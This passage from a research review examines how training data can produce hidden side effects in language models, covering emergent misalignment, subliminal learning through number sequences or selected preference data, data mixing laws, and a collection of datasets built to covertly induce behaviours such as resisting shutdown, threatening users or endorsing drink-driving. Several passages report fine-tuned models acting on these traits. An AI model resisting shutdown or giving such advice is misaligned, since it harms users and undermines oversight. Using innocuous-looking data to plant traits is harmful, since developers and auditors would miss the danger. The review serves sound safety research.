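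If this explanation is right, training on the same answers should have different effects depending on the requests they respond to. Experiments with inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, support this. When the prompts explicitly requested insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also expect stories about AI systems to influence the assistant, since it is an AI character. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining data made assistants behave worse, while adding descriptions of benign AI behaviour made them behave better.

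If training selects an existing character, the internal changes should involve features that the model acquired in pretraining. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became notably more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening the feature increased misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment.

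Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models, including some for sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. This shows only that the features can cause misalignment. Changing them in misaligned models brought misalignment almost back to its original level, which is better evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through these features. Among a million web documents, those most closely connected with the features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

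However, the route may depend on how developers train the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a persona direction that causes misalignment in a Qwen model, but whether fine-tuning uses it depends on the method. Transplanting it into a related model made only 2.8% of answers misaligned. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. A model that had merely switched to a villain should still play other roles consistently, so they have models answer a moral questionnaire in many roles. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own explanation is. They also note that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the internal evidence look stronger than it is.

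### Small effects that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain hidden effects without referring to characters. They start from a regularity in the probabilities that language models compute. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r, approximately:

**log probability of r given p and s = ψ(p, r) · φ(s)**

ψ turns the prompt and response into a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and φ does the same for the system prompt. The effect of an instruction such as "answer in Spanish" is then a direction, which is φ with the instruction minus φ without it. Almost any training example has a small positive or negative correlation with this direction, even if it has nothing to do with Spanish.

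In an ordinary dataset these correlations mostly cancel out. If 10,000 examples each contribute +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction. If all 10,000 contribute +0.01, the total is 100. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected examples with high correlations from an existing preference dataset and trained models on them. One model answered in Spanish although the original data contained no Spanish. Models trained on other selections showed a preference for an animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

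The distinctive prediction is that someone could cause such effects just by choosing among innocent examples, without a teacher model or any misconduct in the data. The effects also carried over to models from other families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) independently confirmed that the selected data strengthen the intended trait more than a random selection does, and Ye and colleagues used a version of the method to build part of their collection of 6,575 datasets with side effects.

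Long and Paulo's results also fit the idea that many small effects add up. When they left out one tenth of the numbers at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily, from 1% without the most favourable tenth to 50% without the least favourable. A few decisive numbers would have produced a jump. But the sums predicted the rate poorly when the researchers calculated them on the model as released. Leaving out the numbers that seemed unfavourable by those estimates raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. The rate reached 50% to 83% when the estimates came from a model trained on the random numbers. A forecaster who had only the starting model would have missed most of the increase.

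When the effects of two datasets add up on a logarithmic scale, they multiply the odds of a behaviour. If each dataset raises the odds of a harmful answer tenfold, the two together will raise them a hundredfold. A developer who tests each dataset separately could miss the danger.

This explanation is compatible with persona selection. Lecture notes from MIT argue that such experiments bring out tendencies already latent in the model instead of giving it new information, and the direction the examples add up to may well belong to a persona. However, a forecaster relying on persona selection would read the examples and imagine their author, which would reveal nothing about the Spanish case. A forecaster using the log-linear explanation would calculate the correlations with a model, but would have to name the behaviour first.

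### A direction copied from the teacher

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation for number sequences. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs.

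The teacher's vector is the average change in activations that the prompt causes, and the student's is the average change that fine-tuning causes. The two became steadily more similar during training. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own vector after training removed more than half of the behaviour, so the vector explains most but not all of the effect.

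A forecaster can therefore test for a trait before training. If steering the original model by adding the vector does not bring out the trait, number sequences should not transmit it either. Across 16 animals, the strength of steering and the strength of transmission had a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and the students acquired none of these preferences. Peacocks were a partial exception, because steering worked well but the student needed ten passes over the data instead of two. The test requires the forecaster to know which trait to look for. Testing a similar trait may not help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that teachers with related preferences, such as for tigers and for lions, need not generate similar data.

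Number sequences are a hard case for persona selection, because loving owls doesn't lead any recognisable kind of person to write 285 instead of 286. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with nonsense strings that can make a model comply with harmful requests. They attribute it to faults in how the model portrays the assistant, much as a character in a story might behave differently if the author were drunk. Such faults could also explain the effect of number sequences, but persona selection would then not predict which traits or models are affected, while Blank and colleagues' explanation makes predictions about both.

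The effects that Aden-Ali and colleagues report cross from one model family to another, but those of number sequences do not. Blank and colleagues explain this difference by arguing that a steering vector has two kinds of effect. Some concern meaning and are similar in all models, while others are quirks of one model. Filtering a list of numbers leaves only the quirks, which do not carry over. In their tests, vectors from an Olmo model made a Qwen model's numbers harder to predict. Selected preference data consist of ordinary text, which can carry both kinds of effect. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* supports this explanation, as it reports that positive feelings about Catholicism, Stalin or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. Training on the output of another company's model is therefore riskier when that output is prose than when it is numbers.

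How much subliminal learning matters in commercial training is still unclear, because the effect is sensitive to the training method. Blank and colleagues obtained it only with low-rank adapters and an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight. Training all the weights did not produce it in three models. Another team obtained it with plain gradient descent after adjusting the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also reports that the student's preference generally disappears unless the context is similar to the one in training, such as having the same system prompt.

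### Ordinary generalisation from similar prompts

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment needs no special explanation, because a model trained on harmful answers gives more of them to prompts that it represents as more similar to the training data. Before fine-tuning several models, they recorded each model's activations on the training data and on 822 chatbot prompts that a model could answer in an evil way. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to prompts whose activations had been closer to the average for the training data. The mean rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

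The correlation is less useful for single prompts than it sounds, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation. They also reported the layer of the model where the method worked best. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question made its average score vary by 52 to 74 points out of 100, and distance did not predict these changes. A direction fitted to the scores did better, but fitting it requires a model that has already had the harmful training, so it cannot be used to forecast the effects of that training. Still, other work also suggests that such generalisation follows regular patterns. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a nearly linear relation, after rescaling, between how often a trained behaviour appears inside and outside its own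 domain.

The strongest evidence that the data matters comes from changing its format. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Datasets in code format caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. A forecaster who considers only what kind of person gives bad medical advice would not expect such a large difference.

Li and colleagues also challenged the idea of a single misalignment direction. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different harmful datasets, but those datasets all consisted of advice. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, and of −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5%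 to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised its misalignment to 15.3%. A developer who relied on one general direction to screen or repair models could therefore make some of them worse.

To test persona selection more directly, the researchers compared fine-tuned models with the same models after an instruction to be evil, or after eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The table shows the correlation between distance and evil:

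| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instructed to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Given eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona. However, the averages exaggerate the contrast between the instruction and fine-tuning, because the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning in Olmo and the opposite pattern in Gemma. The comparison also assumes that a persona would appear equally in every context, but fine-tuning could select a persona that appears more strongly in contexts resembling the training data.

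Inoculation prompting is the best evidence for persona selection, but it has an alternative explanation along the lines of Li and colleagues' work. Adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts may move them further from ordinary questions, so that less of the misbehaviour carries over. If the request only increases this distance, the model should still misbehave on test prompts that resemble the altered training prompts, whereas it should behave well on them if the request removes the evidence of malice. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation hid misalignment from general evaluations but left it intact on prompts resembling the training context. This supports the distance explanation, at least for where misbehaviour appears.

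Distance might predict which questions will get nineteenth-century answers from the model trained on bird names, but not what those answers will be, such as that the US has 38 states. To predict the answers, a forecaster has to know what tends to go with archaic bird names in the pretraining text, which is what persona selection is about. Distance also doesn't explain why training on a narrow task changes behaviour outside it. Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad solution is easier for the optimiser to find than the narrow one. If a model already represents malicious characters, making it malicious in general may take a smaller change to the weights than making it malicious only when it writes code.

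## Extrapolating from small training runs

Developers usually choose a pretraining mixture by experiment rather than from a theory of how data generalise. They train small models, known as proxies, on several mixtures, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the large run. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the version that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3. The developers train a "swarm" of proxies on different mixtures of the same sources and score each proxy on a set of benchmarks. They then fit a formula that predicts the scores from each source's share of the mixture, and search for the mixture with the best predicted score.

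By default, each proxy has 30 million weights, and m sources require 3 × (m + 1) proxies, so web text divided into 24 topics requires 75. If the number of tokens per weight stays the same, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so all 75 proxies together use about 7% as much compute as one model with a billion weights. With the team's best mixture, a model of that size needed only a third as many training steps to match one trained on the sources in their natural proportions.

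### The data mixing law

The best-known formula comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, first released in 2024. It predicts the loss on one type of text, such as code, from the shares r₁, r₂ and so on of the training sources:

**loss = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …)**

Here c is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, k scales the rest, and each t measures the effect of one source. A negative t means the source helps. Researchers estimate c, k and t from the small runs, separately for each type of test text.

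Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains three proxies on mixtures of code and web text, and wants the lowest average loss on the two:

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.80 | 3.10 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 3.20 | 2.30 |
| 75% | 1.20 | 3.40 | 2.30 |
| 62.5% (predicted) | 1.28 | 3.28 | 2.28 |

The loss on code falls by 0.4 and then by 0.2. If the falls kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to another 0.2, so c would be 1.0. The loss above c is then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which matches 1.6 × exp(−2.77 × share of code). By the same reasoning, c is 3.0 for web text. The average of the two curves is lowest at 62.5% code, a mixture the developer has not tried.

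Ye, Liu and colleagues found this pattern in models with 70 and 160 million weights, trained on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. They then trained models on 32 mixtures of code, web pages and books, fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error for the loss on code was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the range. The errors for books and web pages were below 0.01.

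The exponential gives each source diminishing returns. *LinMix* (2026) instead uses a linear model with one coefficient per source, and in one limiting case the best mixture contains as much as possible of the highest-scoring source, then of the next. The exponential also makes the sources' effects multiply, so they add on a logarithmic scale. The law therefore cannot represent interactions on that scale, such as code helping with mathematics only if the mixture also contains scientific text.

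To predict a large run, Ye, Liu and colleagues combined the mixing law with two older scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training gets longer and as models get bigger. For each mixture they tried, they extrapolated the small models' losses to more training steps, then to a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A billion-weight model trained on the mixture that the fitted law predicted would be best did about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the standard mixture.

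### From small models to large ones

*Aioli* (2024) later confirmed that the formula fits full training runs well, with an average R-squared of 0.991 across six sets of data. However, the mixing methods then in use estimated the formula's coefficients inaccurately, so their results were inconsistent. Chen, Murray and colleagues point out that each new mixing method comes with its own formula and a good fit to support it. In their comparison, the best formula depended on the number of proxies, although a version of the exponential law did best overall.

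A good fit is weak evidence for a formula because predicting a new mixture is usually interpolation. Each dataset's share is between 0 and 1, so the new mixture falls among those already tried, where many formulas predict well. But the large model is far bigger than any of the proxies, so predicting its behaviour requires extrapolation.

Many methods therefore assume that the best mixture for the proxies is also the best for the large model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a type of formula in which this is always true, because the mixture changes only the floor, which is the lowest loss that a model can reach. The gap between two mixtures is then the same at every scale. If the mixture also affects the rest of the loss, the ranking of mixtures can change with scale. Suppose mixture A has a floor of 2.0 and a proxy's loss is 1.0 above it, while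 mixture B has a floor of 2.1 and a proxy's loss is 0.8 above it. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in model size halves the part above the floor. The proxy does better on B, with a loss of 2.9 compared with 3.0 on A, but a model 100 times larger does better on A, with a loss of 2.25 compared with 2.30 on B.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that loss falls faster with more data for some mixtures than for others. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, training on ten times as many tokens reduced the part of the loss that depends on data by a factor of about 2.8 when the mixture included code, but only about 1.5 when it did not. An experiment that is too small will therefore understate the value of including code.

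Researchers disagree about how small a proxy model can usefully be. *RegMix* used 512 proxies with only a million weights each to choose the mixture for a model 1,000 times larger. Chen, Murray and colleagues consider proxies that small unreliable. When they trained proxies and billion-weight models on the same mixtures, the rank correlation between the proxies' results and the large models' results was only 0.73 for proxies with a million weights, but above 0.89 for those with 15 million or more.

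Small runs can also miss the effect of repetition. If a source has 10 billion tokens and makes up 30% of the training mixture, a proxy trained on 3 billion tokens uses less than a tenth of it, but a model trained on 100 billion tokens goes through it three times. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore limit repetition when they search for the best mixture, which changes the result considerably.

A formula that predicts losses well is not always the best at predicting the difference between two mixtures, which a forecaster needs to estimate a dataset's effect. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies models that use only some of their weights for each token. A formula that accounted for repetition predicted losses more accurately than one that accounted for the mix of languages. But adding the mix of languages to an otherwise identical formula reduced the error in the predicted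 difference between two mixtures by 24%.

### Picking the better dataset

Developers often need to know only which of two datasets is better. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small training runs predict this correctly. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion weights, and three random seeds. The datasets included popular web collections and variants of them that were filtered differently or had sources such as code removed. For each of the 300 possible pairs, the researchers checked whether the dataset that produced better small models also produced billion-weight models with a higher average score across ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds.

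Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and used about 2% of the computing needed for the large model. None of eight methods that fit a curve to several sizes beat a comparison at a single size for the same amount of computing, even though a curve can anticipate a change in the datasets' ranking. The curves for different datasets often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Even at a billion weights, retraining noise had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points for some datasets. Every mistake also counts equally in the 80% figure, whether the datasets are nearly tied or far apart.

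Accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but almost nothing smaller than the full-sized model worked for the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Benchmarks were more predictable when retraining noise was low or when the datasets led to widely different scores. Recording the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer improved choices on two programming benchmarks from near chance to 80% correct, but choices on two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance. All of these benchmarks measure ability, so the results are little help in judging how well small models predict behaviour such as deception.

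*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) provides further evidence that data affect small and large models in similar ways. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models with 57 million and 760 million weights on ten datasets. The small and large models' losses on six test sets were highly correlated, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The correlation held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. However, six of the ten datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and datasets that different are easier to rank than two filtered versions of the same web pages.

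The correlation was weaker for models with 40 million weights on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering benchmarks. It was also less reliable for individual questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, small and large models responded to the choice of data in the same way on the great majority of questions, but on SQuAD they often did not. A proxy may therefore predict the average result on a benchmark well, but not which answers will change.

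### Thresholds

All of these methods work best when a model's behaviour changes gradually with its size and its data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show that it can also change abruptly. They mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and tested how many of these facts the models could complete. Models with 70 million weights learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. In models with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

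Model size had a similar threshold. With the share held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. Longer training did not help much. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million weights was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of the facts. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so they are not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

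The researchers attribute the jumps to limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most. Suppose the first unit of capacity used for web text reduces the loss by 100, the second by 90, the third by 80 and so on, while each unit used for biographies reduces it by 35. The first seven units go to web text, so a model with only seven units learns no biographies. A larger model uses its eighth unit and those after it for biographies until it has learned them all. If biographies make up a larger share of the training data, so that each unit used for them reduces the loss by 65, the model starts learning them at the fifth unit.

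*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* uses the same idea of competition for capacity to explain why smooth mixing laws hold. The paper fits a formula to small models and uses it to choose effective mixtures for larger ones. Smooth laws are compatible with jumps in learning because a large source contains many skills and facts with different thresholds, and their jumps can blend into a smooth curve. Gu and colleagues likewise expect the jumps to be less visible in varied real data, although a single fact may still be learned only above a certain frequency.

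This makes thresholds partly predictable. The theory implies that the frequency a fact needs falls as a power of the model's size:

**required frequency ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(a + 1)**

Here *a* describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with model size. In the experiments, *a* was about 0.28, so the predicted exponent was 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models also followed a power law on questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, though the exponent varied between families.

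If a small source contains dangerous facts, a test with a small model may therefore find no effect, even though a larger model trained on the same mixture would learn them. A model can also learn more from less data. In one experiment, models with 410 million weights learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers discarded nearly half of them at random but kept the biographies' share of training the same, each remaining biography came up more often, and accuracy rose to 40%.

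### Interactions between sources

Thresholds concern one source at a time. To predict the effect of combining sources, a formula may also need a term for each pair, and the compute required rises quickly as sources are added. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the number of proxies they needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. The number of pairs grows faster, and 24 sources form 276 pairs.

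Hamidieh and colleagues avoided many new training runs by using 52 existing models. In their formula, combining two sources that go well together has the same effect as adding training tokens. This bonus depends mainly on the scarcer source and is zero if either is absent. But the estimated bonuses, such as the one for code with mathematics, are only associations across the existing models. Those models' mixtures varied in only a few ways, so the formula may credit a pair of sources for something else the models had in common. The team also trained models to check its predictions, but it chose their mixtures using only the sources' separate effects, so these checks do not settle whether the estimated bonuses are correct.

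*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) tests pairs more directly, using models fine-tuned on combinations of seven instruction datasets. Its formula has a term for each dataset and for each of the 21 pairs. The formula's predictions for combinations left out of the fitting had an R-squared of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.52 in three settings, while a formula that used only the number of datasets scored close to zero. Dataset A can improve results on B's subject while B worsens results on A's, so a single "compatibility" score for each pair would not be enough.

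A combination of d datasets contains d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair had the same interaction, the results would look exactly as if only the number of datasets mattered. Such experiments can therefore show only that some pairs interact more than others.

Better predictions of interactions have also not reliably led to better choices of data. Using the pair terms to choose datasets raised the gain from 5.0 to 5.4 percentage points with one model, but lowered it from 5.8 to 4.9 with another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for interactions among more than two groups of data. Its method was better at discovering the interactions, but simpler methods were just as good at finding the best combination. These results do not show that interactions are unimportant for safety. A rough formula may be enough to find one good combination, but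 a developer who wants to rule out harm also needs to know about the bad ones.

### From one subject to another

The closest equivalent to a mixing law for behaviour comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who studied how bad behaviour spreads from one subject to others, as in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave such answers about other subjects, such as DIY repairs. By varying the learning rate and other settings, they produced models that ranged from almost unchanged to almost always unsafe.

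The two rates fall close to a straight line after a probit transform. This replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 98% is about 2, while 16% becomes −1. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, where percentages have little room to change. Because 0% and 100% have no finite probit, the researchers add half an answer to the count and one to the total, so 0 unsafe answers out of 256 count as 0.5 out of 257. The line is:

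**probit(out-of-domain rate) = α + β × probit(in-domain rate)**

The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and the intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted all five models with an R-squared of at least 0.9.

That shows how well a line describes models the researchers had already measured. To test real forecasts, they left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the fifth model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. The median R-squared was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted less accurately than the model's own average would have.

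OLMo 3 was the clearest exception. When the researchers trained models on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested them on medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Someone relying on the other models would have expected OLMo's unsafe medical advice to increase much faster than it did. The largest model was also only twice as big as the smallest, so the results do not show that a model with 100 million weights can predict the behaviour of one with 100 billion.

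Most training settings moved models along the line without changing its slope. A lower learning rate, for example, reduced unsafe DIY advice mainly because the model also learned less of the unsafe medical advice. The slope did change when the researchers trained only three layers of the model and froze the rest. From medicine to DIY, it was 0.63 for the three layers nearest the input and 0.37 for the three nearest the output. With an invented intercept of −0.5 for both, the predicted rates of unsafe DIY advice are:

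| Unsafe medical advice | Probit | Unsafe DIY advice, first three layers trained | Unsafe DIY advice, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 2 | 78% | 59% |

For the third row, the calculation is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, which is the probit of 55%. If the intercepts are equal, training the last layers reduces the spread only when the model has learned the behaviour well, and increases it when the in-domain rate is below 50%.

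The actual results also depended on how well the models had learned the behaviour. For unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues compared models with nearly the same in-domain rate across all the pairs of subjects. Training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 percentage points overall, but by 28 points where the in-domain rate was at least 50%. Whichever layers the researchers trained, models were about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the one in the training data.

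The line also depends on how the LLM judge defines the behaviour. The team's own judge rated 25% of a set of medical and DIY answers as unsafe, but only 4% of the same answers met a stricter definition from earlier research on emergent misalignment. Both definitions gave roughly straight lines, but a forecaster who fitted the line using one and measured the new model using the other would get the wrong answer.

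A forecaster also needs both rates from several fine-tuned models to fit the line, and the new model's in-domain rate after fine-tuning to apply it. Liu and colleagues attempted the harder task of forecasting before any such fine-tuning, with only moderate success.

Developers have to fit a new line for each pair of subjects. A line from medicine to DIY contains no information about cooking, and one for unsafe advice contains none about deception. A developer can use the line to predict how large a known side effect will be in the next model, but not to find a side effect that nobody thought to measure.

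## Predicting side effects by reading the data

The simplest way to look for side effects is to read the dataset and consider what it might do to a model. A person or a language model can do this before training, without access to the model's weights, and may think of effects that nobody has planned to measure. Until recently it was hard to say how well this works, because researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released a collection of 6,575.

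### What counts as a surprising side effect

Each dataset in the collection targets one of eight behaviours and has about 150 prompts with answers. Four of the behaviours concern safety: encouraging self-harm, treating drink-driving as normal, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The other four are talking as if living in the nineteenth century, losing composure with hostile users, pushing academic careers, and siding with an advanced alien civilisation against humanity.

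A dataset has to meet three criteria, the first of which is that it brings out the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on each dataset and had an LLM judge score its answers to test prompts. Most of the prompts for self-harm and drink-driving do not mention the subject, so the model has to bring it up itself. Of the 80 drink-driving prompts, 48 just ask about things like commutes, road trips and nights out. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 raised the score above the threshold and produced at least three answers with some sign of the behaviour.

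The second criterion is that the dataset looks natural. A language model compared datasets in pairs and chose the one in each pair that looked more like real post-training data. Single comparisons were unreliable. Among pairs where the model gave a clear verdict in both orders, swapping the order changed its choice 42% of the time. The researchers therefore used 16 comparisons per dataset to calculate a chess-style rating, which was much more stable. Many of the datasets rated as high as samples of Tulu 3, a public post-training collection.

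The third is that the effect surprises someone who reads the data. To measure this, three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the whole dataset and chose which of eight behaviours it would cause. The surprise score is the fraction that chose wrongly. In a separate open-ended test, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four likely side effects, and a judge compared them with the actual behaviour. The collection has no minimum for naturalness or surprise, so it includes easy cases too.

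At least one of the three GPT-5.6 auditors identified the intended behaviour for 80% of the datasets, whereas three random guesses would include the right answer 33% of the time. One of the datasets that all three missed opens with questions about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain carrying the one when adding. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home".

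The same answer later advised against driving for the next 24 hours, so it may have been a confused answer rather than an endorsement of drink-driving. Domingues and colleagues warn against mistaking a loss of ability for misalignment, and their warning applies especially to such a small model.

### How well people and language models predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets. They excluded four who failed to recognise the behaviour in a dataset that displayed it openly. The remaining 21, most of them PhD students, made 168 predictions, choosing from the eight behaviours each time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the same datasets three times each.

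The researchers had planned to count only the intended behaviour as correct. They then discovered that every one of the 64 datasets also caused at least one other behaviour, so they fine-tuned two more models on each dataset and accepted any behaviour that both models showed. The last row of the table is for comparison:

| Forecaster | Intended behaviour only | Any behaviour the dataset caused |
|---|---|---|
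| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | 67% |

The participants scored only 8 points above chance under the first rule and 13 points above under the second, each with a 95% confidence interval about 14 points wide. They scored 24 points above chance on datasets where all three automated auditors had been right, and 5 points above on datasets where none had been. They were also right more often when they were more confident.

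GPT-5.6 Sol learned less from the data than its 86% score suggests. It named the intended behaviour in 110 of its 192 answers. Another 64 answers were "resists shutdown", and 44 of those (69%) counted as correct. But 67% of the datasets cause resistance to shutdown, so giving that answer for datasets picked at random would have worked about as well. Only 12 of its remaining answers named some other behaviour that the dataset caused. Ye and colleagues believe resistance to shutdown is so common because fine-tuning on their datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with prompts about shutdown, which it often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals before.

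A larger check also gave little evidence that auditors who miss the intended effect notice other real ones. Across 540 datasets from an extended version of the collection, 28% of the auditors' wrong answers named another behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 17% of random wrong answers. But when the researchers stopped giving credit for the two most common effects, the auditors' figure fell to 9%, compared with 12% for random wrong answers.

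The 57% also depends on how the researchers chose the 64 datasets. For each behaviour, they took equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two and all three of the auditors had identified. This fixed the three auditors' average at 50% on this sample, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them. A sample with more easy datasets would have given a higher score. The model's lead over the participants is more informative because both were given the same datasets, but the participants usually saw fewer examples from each. The model's prompt contained all 150 examples, while participants saw ten at first, opened more in 35% of trials, and took a median of 2.6 minutes. A specialist with a day to read the data might do better.

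Neither the participants nor the model could answer that a dataset would have no effect. Ye and colleagues removed that option for the automated auditors because the auditors chose it too often in an early experiment. The scores therefore do not measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about harmless data, which matters a great deal to a developer screening hundreds of datasets.

### How stable the effects are

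A forecast can also count as wrong because the effect itself is unreliable. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the 540 datasets, only 75% again passed the original threshold for their intended behaviour. The old and new scores correlated at 0.96, so effect sizes were fairly consistent, and the failures were mostly weak effects close to the threshold. Some failures are expected because selecting datasets that passed once favours lucky runs.

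The original threshold was also too low for some behaviours, because models fine-tuned on ordinary data could exceed it. For the extended collection of 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviours, the researchers therefore fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of Tulu 3 and required a dataset to score more than three standard deviations above those models' average. If ordinary data gave an average score of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, the threshold would be 0.07. Only 66% of the 540 datasets passed again under this stricter test.

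Even under the stricter rule, a dataset tends to have several side effects. Among the datasets that reproduced their intended behaviour, 96% also caused at least one of the other 17 behaviours, and the average was four. Resistance to shutdown appeared in 71%, endorsing users' delusions in 68%, and arguing for faster AI development in 56%, so an auditor who predicts these three for every dataset will often be right without reading any of the data.

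Most of the effects carry over to other models. Of the original datasets, 72% raised the intended behaviour in all five other models tested (two Llama models and three larger Qwen models). The figure ranged from 55% for drink-driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona. These tests used the lower threshold, so some of the apparent transfer may be an effect of fine-tuning in general. The datasets that no auditor could read correctly were much less likely to affect all five models.

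### Training a forecaster

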